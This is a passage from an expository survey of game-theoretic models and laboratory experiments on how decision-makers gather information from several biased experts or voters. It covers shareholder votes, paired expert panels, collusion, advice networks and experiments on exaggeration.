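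Suppose a company is considering an acquisition that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each shareholder has an independent signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. The shareholders gain 1 from a good acquisition and lose 1 from a bad one. The manager also loses 1 from a bad one but gains t > 1 from a good one. The manager and shareholders would agree if they knew the truth, but under uncertainty she is more willing to take the risk. The shareholders favour the acquisition if the odds that it is good are at least 1 to 1, while she needs odds of only 1 to t.

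Kailin Chen (2025), in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, explains why the votes may tell her nothing, however many there are:

1. The manager goes ahead at the lowest number of yes votes that makes the odds good enough for her. With one vote fewer, the odds must be below 1/t.
2. A shareholder with a favourable signal considers the case where his vote decides. He has the same evidence as she would have with one yes vote fewer, except that his favourable signal takes the place of one no vote.
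3. That replacement multiplies the odds by at most (7/3)², or 5.4, because a no vote is at worst an honest report of an unfavourable signal.
4. He therefore thinks the odds are below 5.4/t. If t is above 5.4, they are below 1 to 1, so he votes no despite his signal.

Ekmekci and Lauermann (2024) show that when t is below 5.4, a large group has an equilibrium in which almost everyone is honest and the manager learns the truth. The manager therefore learns either the truth or nothing, depending on how good each person's evidence is. If the signals are right only 60 per cent of the time, the limit on t falls to 2.25. Battaglini's main point about protests is that a policymaker can't learn from citizens who each know too little, even if millions march.

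When people share information in small groups before deciding whether to protest, each has better evidence, which can bring the group back under the limit. Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (2020), in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, tested this in a laboratory and online and found that sharing reduced the damage from a large conflict of interest.

### When some states set the crowd against the decision-maker

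Chen adds a state in which the manager and the shareholders would disagree even if they knew the truth. For example, a mediocre acquisition might please a manager who wants to run a bigger company but lose money for the shareholders. The all-or-nothing result then no longer holds, because with enough shareholders, each vote conveys almost no information even when their evidence is good.

Suppose a shareholder gets a favourable signal with probability 0.3 if the acquisition is bad, 0.5 if it is mediocre and 0.7 if it is good. If 1,000 shareholders vote honestly, about 300, 500 or 700 of them will vote yes. The manager wants to go ahead if the acquisition is mediocre or good, so she sets her cut-off somewhere between 300 and 500. A vote can change her decision only if the count is near that cut-off, which would be almost impossible for a good acquisition. A shareholder should therefore assume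 that if his vote matters, the acquisition is bad or mediocre. He opposes it in both cases, so he votes no whatever his signal.

In any informative equilibrium, shareholders with unfavourable signals vote no, and those with favourable signals almost always vote no too. The expected number of yes votes stays below a fixed limit however many shareholders there are. Suppose 10 per cent of acquisitions are mediocre, the rest are equally likely to be good or bad, and t is 1, so the manager and shareholders disagree only about mediocre acquisitions. In the best equilibrium for a very large company, she goes ahead if she gets at least seven yes votes. On average, a bad acquisition gets about four yes votes and a good one about ten. She accepts 13 per cent of the bad acquisitions and rejects 15 per cent of the good ones. She could do better with honest signals from just seven shareholders. If the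 probability of a mediocre acquisition is above about 17 per cent, she learns nothing from the vote.

A more detailed ballot doesn't help. In Chen's model, shareholders can have many possible signals and give a score instead of a yes or no. In equilibria where better signals lead to higher scores, every shareholder in a large group without the best possible signal gives the lowest score, and so do most of those who have it.

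The change can also be abrupt. With t = 3, a large group of shareholders can tell the manager everything if mediocre acquisitions are impossible, but a large enough group tells her nothing if such acquisitions have any positive probability. This is because each vote against carries almost no information once nearly everyone votes against. Replacing one of these votes with a favourable signal then multiplies the odds by only 7/3, so the limit on t falls from 5.4 to about 2.3.

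This result applies to large groups, and in a small group a remote possibility may do no harm. Suppose the chance that an acquisition is mediocre is one in a million. Honest votes are more likely to split evenly if the acquisition is mediocre than if it is good, and the difference grows quickly with the number of voters. After an even split among 100 shareholders, the acquisition is still about 80 times as likely to be good as mediocre. With 200 shareholders, it is about 75 times as likely to be mediocre as good, and honest voting breaks down.

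Chen's proofs cover equilibria in which all the shareholders behave alike. Chen conjectures that if they can behave differently, the manager does best when a fixed number of them vote honestly and the rest ignore their signals. This would resemble the case in which the minister listens to only eight doctors.

The manager could learn much more if she could commit in advance to how she will respond. An ordinary majority rule would give the shareholders what they want and reject mediocre acquisitions. Chen shows that the manager can get almost exactly what she wants by choosing secretly between two cut-offs for the number of yes votes. With 1,000 shareholders, she might nearly always use a cut-off of 400 and very occasionally one close to 700. When the higher cut-off applies, a vote matters only if the acquisition is probably good, so shareholders have a reason to vote yes. With the right probabilities,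 this offsets their reason to vote no under the lower cut-off, and each shareholder votes honestly. The manager loses very little because she rarely uses the higher cut-off. Valsecchi describes a related scheme by Gerardi and colleagues (2005), in which a decision-maker who consults many poorly informed experts can get their information by departing only slightly from the action she would otherwise choose.

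## Experts who talk to each other, and networks of advice

A journal editor usually keeps referees from learning who the other referees are, while a government that appoints an advisory panel expects its members to talk and agree on a recommendation. Earlier models give reasons for both practices. Like-minded experts who meet can agree to exaggerate, but experts who pool weak evidence may become informative enough to be worth hearing. Whether it helps to let experts talk to each other depends on what they want, what they can prove and who else they talk to.

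### Why separate experts may reveal nothing

Suppose a minister must decide whether to approve a vaccine for emergency use, and four experts have each run a separate trial. Each trial has a 1/4 chance of being favourable, whatever the others show. If S is the number of favourable trials, approval is worth S − 1.2 to the minister and S − 2.3 to each expert. Rejection is worth 0 to everyone. The minister therefore wants to approve only if at least two trials are favourable, while the experts want approval only if at least three are. An expert with a favourable result can either prove it or hide it and say that the trial was unfavourable.

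This is an example of the model in *Eliciting Information From Multiple Experts* (Wolinsky 1999, published in a journal in 2002). If the experts report separately, the minister learns nothing useful. To see why, suppose they are all honest, so she approves when two trials are favourable. An expert with a favourable result can change her decision only if exactly one other trial is favourable. The total is then two, which is too few for him to want approval, so he hides his result.

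Cabau and Li (2022), in *Verifiability and effective persuasion*, give a general argument that rules out every other plan too. With the numbers in the example, it goes as follows:

1. An expert's favourable result matters only if the minister would reject the vaccine without it.
2. She rejects only if she expects at most 1.2 favourable trials, so the other three experts can account for at most 1.2.
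3. His own result brings the expected total to at most 2.2. He needs 2.3, so he hides it.

The argument works because the minister and the experts are more than one trial apart, and a single expert can add only one trial.

### Conferring in pairs

Two experts who pool their results can add two trials at once. Suppose the minister lets the experts confer in pairs but keeps the pairs apart. Each pair tells her whether both of its trials were favourable, and she approves if at least one pair says yes.

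A pair with two favourable trials can change the minister's decision only if the other pair says no. In that case the other pair has 0.4 favourable trials on average. The expected total is 2.4, just above the 2.3 the experts need, so the pair says yes. A pair with one favourable trial expects a total of 1.4 and says no. The minister is willing to follow this advice because she expects only 0.8 favourable trials if both pairs say no and at least 2.4 otherwise.

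| Arrangement | When she approves | Her expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Experts report separately | never | 0 |
| All four confer | at least three favourable trials | 0.095 |
| Experts confer in two pairs | at least three, or two in the same pair | 0.152 |
| She sees every result | at least two | 0.264 |

If all four experts confer, they behave like one expert and recommend approval only when it suits them. If they confer only in pairs, they sometimes recommend approval when only two trials are favourable, because the pair that recommends it doesn't know that the other pair has no favourable trials. Wolinsky's main finding is that letting experts talk only within certain groups can elicit more information than banning communication or letting everyone talk. If the decision-maker can also commit to a rule in advance, she can in some cases get her best outcome in every state but one.

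Whether the experts need to confer depends on what they can prove. Suppose each expert looks for a side effect and can document one if he finds it, but can't prove that he found none. Cabau and Li show that experts who don't confer can then reveal everything. An expert whose report matters would like the minister to reject the vaccine, so he shows her any side effect he has found, and he can't invent one if he has found none. The reports are honest because the experts can prove the kind of result that supports their bias.

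Conferring can also help when the decision isn't a simple yes or no. Migrow (2018), in *Designing Communication Hierarchies*, uses the earlier setting in which a minister funds a treatment in proportion to the share of patients it helps. Suppose there are two doctors, each with one patient and a bias of 0.18. If they report separately, neither can be honest, since even a lone doctor needs a bias of at most 1/6. Now let the first doctor tell the second his patient's result, and let the second tell the minister only whether at least one patient improved. She chooses 0.25 if neither did and 0.625 otherwise. If neither patient improved, the doctors want 0.43, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.625, so they tell the truth. The minister's expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.052.

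Combining the results makes the report vaguer, so the smallest possible lie is bigger. The arrangement works for biases up to 3/16. If the bias is 1/8 or less, the minister should hear the doctors separately, because both will be honest and she will learn both results.

Migrow finds that larger organisations should group employees with similar biases. Each group has a leader who collects the members' information and passes on a coarse summary. Keeping employees apart can also help, because an employee who doesn't know what the others have seen can't tell as easily when lying would benefit them.

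### Collusion

These arrangements work only if the decision-maker can control who talks to whom. In the vaccine example, each expert's expected gain is 0.018 if they confer in pairs and 0.039 if all four confer. The pairs therefore have a reason to confer with each other secretly. If they do, the minister's gain falls from 0.152 to 0.095, though this is still better than hearing the experts separately.

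Secret meetings do more damage when separate reports would have been fully informative, as under the lower-report rule. *The Organization of Expertise in the Presence of Communication* (2009) treats letting experts communicate as a trade-off between the synergies it creates and the opportunity it gives them to collude. A decision-maker who can commit to a rule is better protected. In *Aggregation of Expert Opinions*, Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite (2008) show that small groups of experts can't manipulate schemes of the kind mentioned earlier, in which she distorts her decisions slightly.

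### Experts who want to look competent

An expert may not care about the decision and may only want people to think he is good at his job. Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov (2023), in *Independent versus Collective Expertise*, study experts of this kind. Some are better than others, but no one, including the experts themselves, knows which. After they give their advice, the truth comes out and the decision-maker judges their ability.

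Suppose two engineers inspect a bridge that everyone thinks is safe with probability 0.75. Each engineer's inspection gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time on average. An engineer whose inspection suggests danger still thinks the bridge is safe with probability 0.56. He expects to look more competent if he says "safe", so he says it, and the decision-maker learns nothing from separate reports.

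If the engineers confer and find that both inspections suggest danger, they put the probability of danger at 0.64 and are willing to say so. If their inspections conflict, the two results cancel out and they say "safe". The decision-maker therefore hears a warning only when both inspections suggest danger, but she still learns more than she would by consulting the engineers separately.

Now suppose everyone starts with a probability of 0.6 that the bridge is safe. One bad inspection is enough to make an engineer think it is probably dangerous, so separate reports are honest and the decision-maker learns both results. If the engineers confer first, they hide any conflict between them. In the joint-report equilibrium that exists for the widest range of starting beliefs, they reveal only whether both inspections contradicted the common view that the bridge is safe, so the decision-maker can't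 distinguish split results from two good inspections.

Catonini and colleagues conclude that experts should confer when the common view is strong and report separately when it is weak. They mention the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where some experts thought the shuttle wasn't ready but their views didn't appear in the final joint recommendation. Larger panels do better because their combined evidence can overcome a stronger common view.

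The conversation has to be private. If identical experts speak publicly in turn, the first has the same incentives as an expert reporting alone. When he repeats the common view, the next expert learns nothing from him and repeats it too.

### Agreement that suits the experts

A decision-maker may feel reassured when two experts give her the same answer without conferring. Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, show that experts can exploit this reassurance if they choose what to investigate.

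Suppose a client owns a factory and thinks demand will recover with probability 0.45. She will close the factory if that probability is 0.3 or less, expand it if it is 0.6 or more, and otherwise wait. Her two consultants each earn a fee of 2 if she expands, 1 if she closes and nothing if she waits.

The consultants can choose a study that always gives a "strong" result if demand will recover, and sometimes gives one if it won't. If they set the error rate correctly, the result is "strong" three times out of four, and demand recovers after 60 per cent of strong results. The client expands after a strong result and closes after a "weak" one, which tells her that demand won't recover. Each consultant earns 1.75 on average, compared with 1.45 from a study that always revealed the truth.

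A lone consultant couldn't earn 1.75. He would always send the report that paid him the most, so all the reports he uses must pay the same on average. At least one of them must leave the client no more optimistic than before. The client won't expand after that report, so the consultant's average fee can't exceed 1.

With two consultants, the client can compare reports. Both consultants use the same study, so if one says "strong" and the other says "weak", she knows that one of them lied. She doesn't know which one, but she can keep her original belief of 0.45 and wait, in which case neither gets a fee. Each consultant therefore reports honestly as long as he expects the other to do so.

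Atakan and colleagues prove that a suitable punishment always exists when two experts with the same interests choose the study that is best for them. The experts then do as well as if they could commit to being honest. The belief behind the punishment is more plausible than the beliefs that keep opposing experts honest on a single question, because it lies between the beliefs that the two reports would justify.

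The client can trust that the consultants have reported the result, but they have chosen a study that gives many false positives. She would do better to choose the study herself. In one of the paper's examples, the experts' favourite study doesn't help the decision-maker, because the action she would have taken without advice is still at least as good as any other after either result. The same example has another equilibrium in which the study is more informative and she does gain. Such an equilibrium exists for almost all starting beliefs at which the experts could benefit from persuading her, as long as none of her actions is redundant.

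The consultants must not confer about what to report, since they would agree to say "strong" every time. They also have to look at the same evidence, because a mismatch between independent studies wouldn't prove that anyone had lied.

### Who is honest with whom

In many organisations, heads of departments make their own decisions and advise one another, rather than all advising a single decision-maker. Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani (2013), in *Strategic information transmission networks*, model this as a network in which a link from one person to another means the first is honest with the second.

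Suppose four hospital directors, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, must each decide how much to spend on a new treatment. As in the minister's problem, θ is the share of patients it helps, and each director has tried it on one patient. Each director wants every hospital to spend θ plus that director's own bias. The biases are 0 for Ana, 0.045 for Ben, 0.09 for Carla and 0.135 for Dev. Before deciding, they simultaneously send each other private messages about whether the treatment worked on their own patients.

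Let kⱼ be the number of people who are honest with director j. Director i can be one of them only if

|bᵢ − bⱼ| ≤ 1/(2(kⱼ + 3)).

This is the same condition as for the doctors who advised the minister, except that each listener now has a patient too. The difference in bias can be at most 0.125 if the listener hears one honest report, 0.1 with two and 0.083 with three. The table shows one of the best equilibria for this group.

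| Listener | Who is honest with this listener | Who isn't, and the difference in bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben and Carla | Dev, 0.135 |
| Ben | Ana and Carla | Dev, 0.09 |
| Carla | Ben and Dev | Ana, 0.09 |
| Dev | Ben and Carla | Ana, 0.135 |

Carla is honest with Ana, but Ana isn't honest with Carla, although the difference in bias is the same in both directions. Ana would like Carla to spend 0.09 less. If Carla heard only one other honest report, she would spend 0.2 less if Ana hid a success. That would leave her spending 0.11 below Ana's ideal instead of 0.09 above, so Ana would be honest. But Carla already hears from Ben and Dev, so Ana's report would be the third. The same lie would then reduce Carla's spending by only 0.167, leaving it 0.077 below Ana's ideal, so Ana would lie. If Dev stopped being honest with Carla, Ana could be honest with her instead.

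This is why someone who already hears many honest reports receives fewer new ones. In the example, Ben and Carla, who have moderate biases, are honest with everyone, while Ana and Dev are each honest with only one person. Galeotti and colleagues find the same pattern in larger groups with evenly spaced biases.

Group size matters for the same reason. Suppose six people share one bias, two share another that differs by 0.08, and everyone is honest within their own group. Each member of the larger group already hears five honest reports, and a sixth could come only from someone whose bias is within 0.056 of their own, which rules out the smaller group. Each member of the smaller group hears only one honest report within the group, so they can get two more from the larger group.

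Honest reports also help more when they are spread evenly across listeners. A listener's expected squared error after k honest reports is 1/(6(k + 3)), so the first report reduces it by 0.014 and the third by only 0.006. Galeotti and colleagues give an example with five people in which everyone prefers three honest reports, each to a different person, over four to the same person.

This model has only one round of messages, so nobody can pass on what they hear. In *Dynamics of strategic information transmission in social networks*, Foerster (2019) lets neighbours talk repeatedly and gives a sufficient condition for an equilibrium in which all the information is shared.

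### When other people's reports don't matter

Hagenbach and Koessler (2009), in *Strategic Communication Networks*, reach a different conclusion about crowding. In their model, the state is the sum of separate parts, and each person knows one of them. For example, four divisions of a company might each know their own share of the cost of a joint project. A division's report changes the listener's estimate by the same amount no matter how many other divisions have reported, so it is no harder to be honest with a well-informed listener.

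The people in this model also want their actions to be close to one another. This makes a speaker's honesty with one listener depend on who else is listening. Let r be the number of people who get the speaker's honest message. He must not want to deceive all of them or any smaller group of r′ people among them. With n people in total, this requires

|bᵢ − b̄′| ≤ (n − 1 + α)(n − 1 − αr′)Δ / (2(n − 1)(n − 1 − αr))

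for every such group. Here b̄′ is the average bias of the people he might deceive, Δ is the difference between the two possible values of his information, and α is the weight that people put on coordination, between 0 and 1.

Hagenbach and Koessler work through an example with four people, whose biases are 0, 3.8, 4.8 and 9. Given the example's other values, a speaker who tells only one person can be honest only if their biases differ by at most 3, so the third person can't be honest with the first alone. If he tells all three, he can be honest with people whose biases differ from his by up to 5, provided that his bias is also close enough to the average bias of each pair of listeners and of all three. He meets these conditions. Deceiving only the first person would put that person's action out of line with everyone else's, which would hurt the speaker too. In the most informative equilibrium,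 the third person tells everyone, the second tells only the third, and the other two tell nobody.

The two models suit different problems. Crowding is likely when several people have evidence about the same thing, such as whether a treatment works, because their reports partly duplicate one another. It is less likely when each person reports something nobody else knows.

### Public and private messages

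Farrell and Gibbons (1989) compared private and public messages from one speaker to two listeners. The speaker can tell each listener something different in private, but a public lie affects both. Under the condition in Galeotti and colleagues' paper, the speaker can be honest in public when his bias is within 0.125 of the average of the listeners' biases, provided nobody else is honest with either listener. The table assumes that the speaker has no bias.

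| Listeners' biases | Honest in private with | Honest in public with |
|---|---|---|
| +0.30 and −0.25 | neither | both |
| +0.10 and +0.14 | the first | both |
| +0.10 and +0.30 | the first | neither |

In the first row, the speaker wants the first listener to choose a lower action and the second a higher one. In private he would lie to both, but in public any lie that improves one action for him worsens the other. Later authors call this mutual discipline. In the last row, he would be honest with the first listener in private, but the second listener's presence makes him lie to both. This is called subversion. Battaglini and Makarov later found support for these effects in an experiment.

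Public messages can also reverse the crowding effect. Suppose an unbiased speaker addresses one listener with a bias of −1 and another with a bias of +1.5. He can't be honest if he is their only source, because he gains more from lowering the second action than he loses from lowering the first. But if someone else is honest with the second listener, that listener reacts less to the speaker's message. The speaker then gives less weight to influencing that listener's action and can be honest with both.

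For two groups of equal size, Galeotti and colleagues find that the better arrangement depends on how much the groups differ. If the difference is moderate, public messages are better, because people who try to mislead the other group would mislead their own group too. If it is large, private messages are better, because people can at least be honest within their own group. It can be better still for each person to address their own group together with a few members of the other, and to send private messages to everyone else.

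### Restricting what people can find out

Even with a single listener, someone who knows more may have more reason to lie. In *Authority and Specialization under Informational Interdependence* (Habermacher, 2022), a company must design two products, and its managers can collect evidence about two attributes that affect both designs. The company benefits from restricting a manager's access to information that he wouldn't reveal anyway.

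The problem already appears with one decision. Suppose the best design is

0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are independent and can each be anything from 0 to 1. A manager with a bias of 0.12 has a yes-or-no signal about θ₁, of the same kind as the doctors' patients. If it is unfavourable and he says so, headquarters chooses 0.37. He wants 0.49. If he claims that it was favourable, headquarters chooses 0.63, which is further from what he wants, so he tells the truth.

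Now suppose he has also seen a favourable signal about θ₂. He wants 0.52, which is closer to 0.63 than to 0.37, so he lies about θ₁. Headquarters can't solve this by asking him about both attributes, or for a vaguer report that combines them, because with this bias he would misreport then too. Headquarters therefore learns nothing from him if he sees both signals, and its expected loss is 0.057. If he sees only the first signal, he reports it honestly and the loss falls to 0.039.

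Restricting access doesn't always help. With a bias of 0.03, the manager would honestly report both signals, so hiding one from him would only deprive the company of information. Whether restriction helps also depends on the kind of disagreement. Habermacher assumes that managers want designs that differ from the company's by a fixed amount, and contrasts this with a model by Deimen and Szalay (2019), in which the two sides disagree about which attribute should determine the decision. In that model, specialising in one attribute makes communication worse.

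## Laboratory experiments with several experts

Most of the results above assume that everyone works out the equilibrium and trusts everyone else to follow it. Experimenters can test this assumption by paying students to play the games. The legislative experiment described earlier tested it with opposed experts and a single question. Other experiments cover questions with two dimensions, experts who speak in turn, and experts with several listeners.

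Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, draw two findings from 25 years of experiments with one expert. Experts convey less as their interests move away from the decision-maker's, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts, but they usually convey more than the theory's equilibrium allows. A second expert may therefore have less to add in the laboratory than in theory.

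### One question for each expert

Lai and colleagues built a set of simple games on Battaglini's idea of asking each expert a different question. The state is one of four equally likely combinations of left or right and up or down. The decision-maker chooses one of the same four combinations and earns most if it matches the state. When the state is "left, up", the payoffs in points are:

| Action | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Decision-maker |
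|---|---|---|---|
| left, up | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| right, up | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| left, down | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| right, down | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Each expert would prefer that the decision maker not choose "left, up". But if expert 2 honestly says "up" and she believes him, expert 1 can get her to choose only "left, up", which is worth 20 to him, or "right, up", which is worth nothing to him, so he honestly says "left". Expert 2 says "up" for the same kind of reason. In this equilibrium she always learns the state. If she consults only expert 1, she chooses correctly half the time in the most informative equilibrium.

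The 492 participants, students in Taiwan, each played one version of the game for 50 rounds with changing partners. The table shows how often the decision-maker chose correctly in the last 30 rounds. Guessing would have been correct 25 per cent of the time.

| Version | Equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, partly aligned | 50% | 39% |
| Two experts, partly aligned | 100% | 48% |
| One expert, fully aligned | 50% | 45% |
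| Two experts, fully aligned | 100% | 73% |
| Two experts, partly aligned, one question each | 100% | 84% |

In the fully aligned version, each expert wants to answer his own question honestly whatever the other expert says. In the partly aligned version, each expert faces one state in which honesty is his better choice only if he is at least 69 per cent sure that the other expert is honest. A second expert helped in both versions, but much less in the partly aligned one, where the experts had to rely on each other.

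In the first four versions, each expert recommended a complete action, such as "right, up", although the decision-maker was meant to use only half of it. Experts took advantage of this in the awkward states. When the state was "left, down" in the partly aligned game, expert 1 recommended his favourite action, "right, up", 47 per cent of the time. In equilibrium, the decision-maker should take "right" from him and "down" from expert 2, and the resulting action, "right, down", is worth nothing to expert 1. When decision-makers in the fully aligned game heard such recommendations, they combined them this way 80 per cent of the time. In the partly aligned game they did so only about half the time, and otherwise they mostly chose an action that gave expert 1 at least as many points as honest advice would have. On average, he earned 21.2 points by recommending his favourite action and 21.3 by being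 honest.

In the last version, expert 1 could say only "left" or "right", and expert 2 only "up" or "down". In theory this restriction makes no difference, because the excluded messages carry no extra information. In practice it raised the share of correct choices from 48 to 84 per cent. Every pair of messages now corresponded to exactly one action, and decision-makers followed it at least 91 per cent of the time. In the awkward states, experts were honest at least 79 per cent of the time, up from 43 per cent at most. Lai and colleagues found almost the same improvement, from 46 to 84 per cent, when expert 1 instead reported which diagonal of the two-by-two grid contained the state. Whether the experts' answers can conflict seems to matter more than how natural the questions are.

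These games are easier than Battaglini's model in one respect, because the experimenters built suitable questions into the payoffs, whereas his decision-maker has to work out the right questions from the experts' biases. The results are good evidence that people can use well-chosen questions, but the experiments didn't test whether people can find such questions themselves.

### Few decision-makers punish disagreement

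In another version, each expert still answered one question, but "right, down" was no longer a possible state. If expert 1 says "right" and expert 2 says "down", the decision-maker knows that at least one of them has lied. The same problem arose earlier, when two analysts' figures added up to more than the whole budget.

To keep both experts honest, she has to respond to this pair of messages by choosing "left, up", which contradicts both, at least 80 per cent of the time. Participants chose it 21 per cent of the time. They chose "right, up" 43 per cent of the time and "left, down" 34 per cent, so they usually believed one expert and assumed the other had lied. Given these responses, an expert in his awkward state could expect 32 to 36 points from lying if the other was honest, compared with 20 from telling the truth.

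Many experts lied in their awkward states. Expert 1's honesty there fell from 89 to 40 per cent and expert 2's from 79 to 41 per cent, although in one of the four sessions expert 2 was still honest 90 per cent of the time. The experts were honest and the decision-maker chose correctly in 50 per cent of rounds, down from 84 per cent when all four states were possible.

The decision-makers had good reason not to punish. If only one expert has lied, the state is either "right, up" or "left, down". Choosing one of these earns 50 points if it is correct and nothing if it is not, which averages 25 if they are equally likely. Punishing earns 20 in either state. When the experimenters asked participants at the end what the state was after such messages, no decision-maker said "left, up". Their reasoning matches Battaglini's test with rare mistakes, which also rules out this equilibrium. Decision-makers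 in the legislative experiment also often punished disagreement too lightly. So the strange beliefs that support some of the theory's fully revealing equilibria appear to be as rare as critics expected.

### Two experts who exaggerate

*Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) used a much larger set of states. Each state was a pair of points, one on each of two circles. Each circle had 360 positions, one per degree, so there were 129,600 possible states. A circle has no ends, so a report of 370° means 10°, and the experts' reports can't point to an impossible state. Each expert recommended a point on each circle, and the decision-maker then chose her own two points.

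The 249 participants were students at New York University. In the main sessions they played 15 rounds, five in each role, and then five more in which everyone was the decision-maker. Vespa and Wilson measured success on a scale where 0 per cent is what the decision-maker would achieve by ignoring the experts and 100 per cent is full revelation. In each version, the two biases were at right angles and about equally large, so Battaglini's method could have revealed everything.

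| Expert 1's bias | Expert 2's bias | Observed success |
|---|---|---|
| (0°, 60°) | (60°, 0°) | 77% |
| (−30°, 50°) | (50°, 30°) | 57% |
| (−45°, 45°) | (45°, 45°) | 40% |

In the first version, each expert is unbiased on one circle, so the decision-maker can follow that expert's advice on it. In the last five rounds, 58 of 240 choices matched the state exactly. In the other two versions together, one choice in 665 did.

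In all three versions, most experts shifted their reports from the true state in the direction of their own bias, often by about as much as the bias. In the first version, for example, they added 48° to 50° on average on the circle where they wanted 60° more, and almost nothing on the other. Full revelation is still possible, because a decision-maker who knows the direction of each exaggeration can work out its size.

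Suppose the biases are those in the last row of the table, the state is (100°, 200°), and expert 1 exaggerates by 20° on each circle while expert 2 exaggerates by 80°:

| | First circle | Second circle |
|---|---|---|
| State | 100° | 200° |
| Expert 1 recommends | 80° | 220° |
| Expert 2 recommends | 180° | 280° |

On the first circle, the experts exaggerate in opposite directions, so the 100° gap between their reports is the sum of the two exaggerations. On the second, they exaggerate in the same direction, so the 60° gap is the difference. The exaggerations must therefore be 80° and 20°. The decision-maker can find the state by adding 20° to expert 1's report on the first circle and subtracting 20° from expert 1's report on the second.

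Participants did not do this. When they decided on one circle, the gap between the reports on the other had no detectable effect in either of the versions where it should have mattered. They used separate rules of thumb for each circle instead:

- When the experts were biased in opposite directions, most decision-makers took an average of the reports and gave more weight to the less biased expert.
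- When the experts were biased in the same direction, more than half started from the lower report and subtracted a fixed amount, often about the size of the smaller bias. Most of the others took an average.

In the example, a decision-maker who follows these rules chooses 130° on the first circle and 175° on the second. The rules work much better in the first version, where giving all the weight to the less biased expert means following the unbiased one. About half of the participants did this, as the equilibrium requires.

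### Why they ignored the other circle

The participants adjusted for the size and direction of the experts' biases on each circle, but they failed to see that a report on one circle contained information about the other. As a result, they often treated the same expert as honest on one circle and as a heavy exaggerator on the other. Vespa and Wilson suggest that people form a sensible estimate for each issue but leave out evidence that seems to belong to a different issue.

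Vespa and Wilson also ran sessions in which participants chose a single point on a flat map. The results were much the same, which makes it less likely that the original display of two separate circles led participants to treat the issues separately. Lack of practice is also a less likely explanation, because giving some participants 15 rounds as the decision-maker at the end instead of five made no substantial difference. The experiment doesn't establish why people think this way.

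To measure the loss from this mistake, Vespa and Wilson calculated how well a decision-maker could have done with the messages the experts actually sent.

| Biases | Observed | Best rule that treats the circles separately | Rule that combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−30°, 50°) and (50°, 30°) | 57% | 75% | 81% |
| (−45°, 45°) and (45°, 45°) | 40% | 59% | 72% |

In the second row, success falls 60 points short of full revelation. The experts account for 28 of those points because their exaggerations didn't always follow the direction of their biases. Treating the circles separately accounts for another 13, and the remaining 19 come from decision-makers who used worse rules or applied them inconsistently.

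The design may account for some of those 19 points. If the experts exaggerate so much that their reports are more than halfway round the circle from each other, the midpoint of the shorter arc between them is on the wrong side. In this version, decision-makers chose a point on the wrong arc in 28 per cent of cases. This couldn't happen with a budget or a tax rate.

So although participants ignored the other circle almost completely, the direct loss was fairly small. The loss could grow over time, because averaging two reports rewards the expert who exaggerates more. Experts with more experience of decision-makers who average might therefore exaggerate further.

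### A second opinion on a single question

In *The limited value of a second opinion*, Minozzi and Woon (2019) studied advice on a single question, where experts can't each be given a separate part of the problem. They compared one expert with two who speak in turn, and varied the size of the experts' biases and whether these were alike or opposed. Krishna and Morgan's theory predicts that a second expert will help when the biases are opposed but not when they are alike. In the experiment, decision-makers did no better with a second opinion in either case.

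The experts' messages differed between the conditions, but decision-makers got the same amount of information from them, which was more than the theory predicts. Minozzi and Woon find this consistent with "naïve exaggeration", in which experts overstate the case in a simple way and decision-makers recognise this and discount the messages. A decision-maker who can already undo one expert's exaggeration has less to gain from a second expert.

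The games with four states fit this explanation, because a lone expert conveyed no more than the theory predicts and a second expert clearly helped. Lai and colleagues suggest that a lone expert in their games could tell the truth about part of the state and still follow the equilibrium, so participants who disliked lying had no need to say more. The legislative experiment also fits, because a lone expert there revealed more than predicted and, in the main sessions, a second expert added little.

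Discounting an exaggeration is harder if the decision-maker doesn't know how biased the expert is. In Minozzi and Woon (2016), *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two experts with private biases reported at the same time on a single question. At first they conveyed more than the equilibrium predicts, but they exaggerated more and more as the experiment went on, and communication unravelled. Models in which people reason only a few steps ahead or learn from what others have done explained only part of this pattern. In another experiment, Minozzi and Woon found that participants were exaggerating persistently by the last round, and concluded that competition between experts crowds out people's reluctance to lie.

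The form of the messages may also contribute. Participants in most of these experiments can only send a number or choose from a short list, and Minozzi and Woon (2025) suggest that this may encourage exaggeration. Advisers outside the laboratory can give reasons for a higher action, but a participant who can send only a number has few ways to argue for one other than sending a bigger number.

### Reporting together or in turn

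In *Cheap Talk Games with Two-Senders and Different Modes of Communication*, Bayindir, Gurdal, Ozdogan and colleagues (2020) studied experts who earn more when the decision-maker is wrong. The state is A or B, with equal probability. If the decision-maker identifies it correctly, she earns 9 Turkish lira and each expert earns 0.5. If she gets it wrong, she earns 1 and each expert earns 4.5. The only equilibrium is babbling, so experts should tell the truth half the time, whether they report at the same time or in turn.

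The 92 participants stayed in groups of four, and one member of each group watched and predicted the outcome. Each group played 12 rounds with simultaneous reports, 12 with reports in turn, and 12 in which the decision-maker chose the order.

| | Simultaneous | In turn |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who told the truth | 54.0% | 53.3% |
| Rounds in which the experts agreed | 51.4% | 46.4% |
| Agreed messages that were true | 58.2% | 54.5% |
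| Agreed messages that the decision-maker followed | 56.5% | 59.6% |

The experts told the truth close to the predicted 50 per cent of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Decision-makers trusted agreement between the experts a little too much, and the error was statistically significant when the experts spoke in turn. In that case, the first expert told the truth exactly half the time. The second told the truth 59 per cent of the time if the first had lied and 54 per cent of the time if the first had been truthful.

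Bayindir and colleagues cautiously advise decision-makers to ask for simultaneous reports, because the experts then agree more often and are more often right when they do. The evidence for this is weak. When the decision-maker chose the order herself, agreed messages were true less often with simultaneous reports (50 per cent) than when the experts spoke in turn (63 per cent). Participants didn't discover a better order either. They chose simultaneous reports in 152 of 276 rounds, and were more likely to do so if simultaneous reports had just earned them the high payoff.

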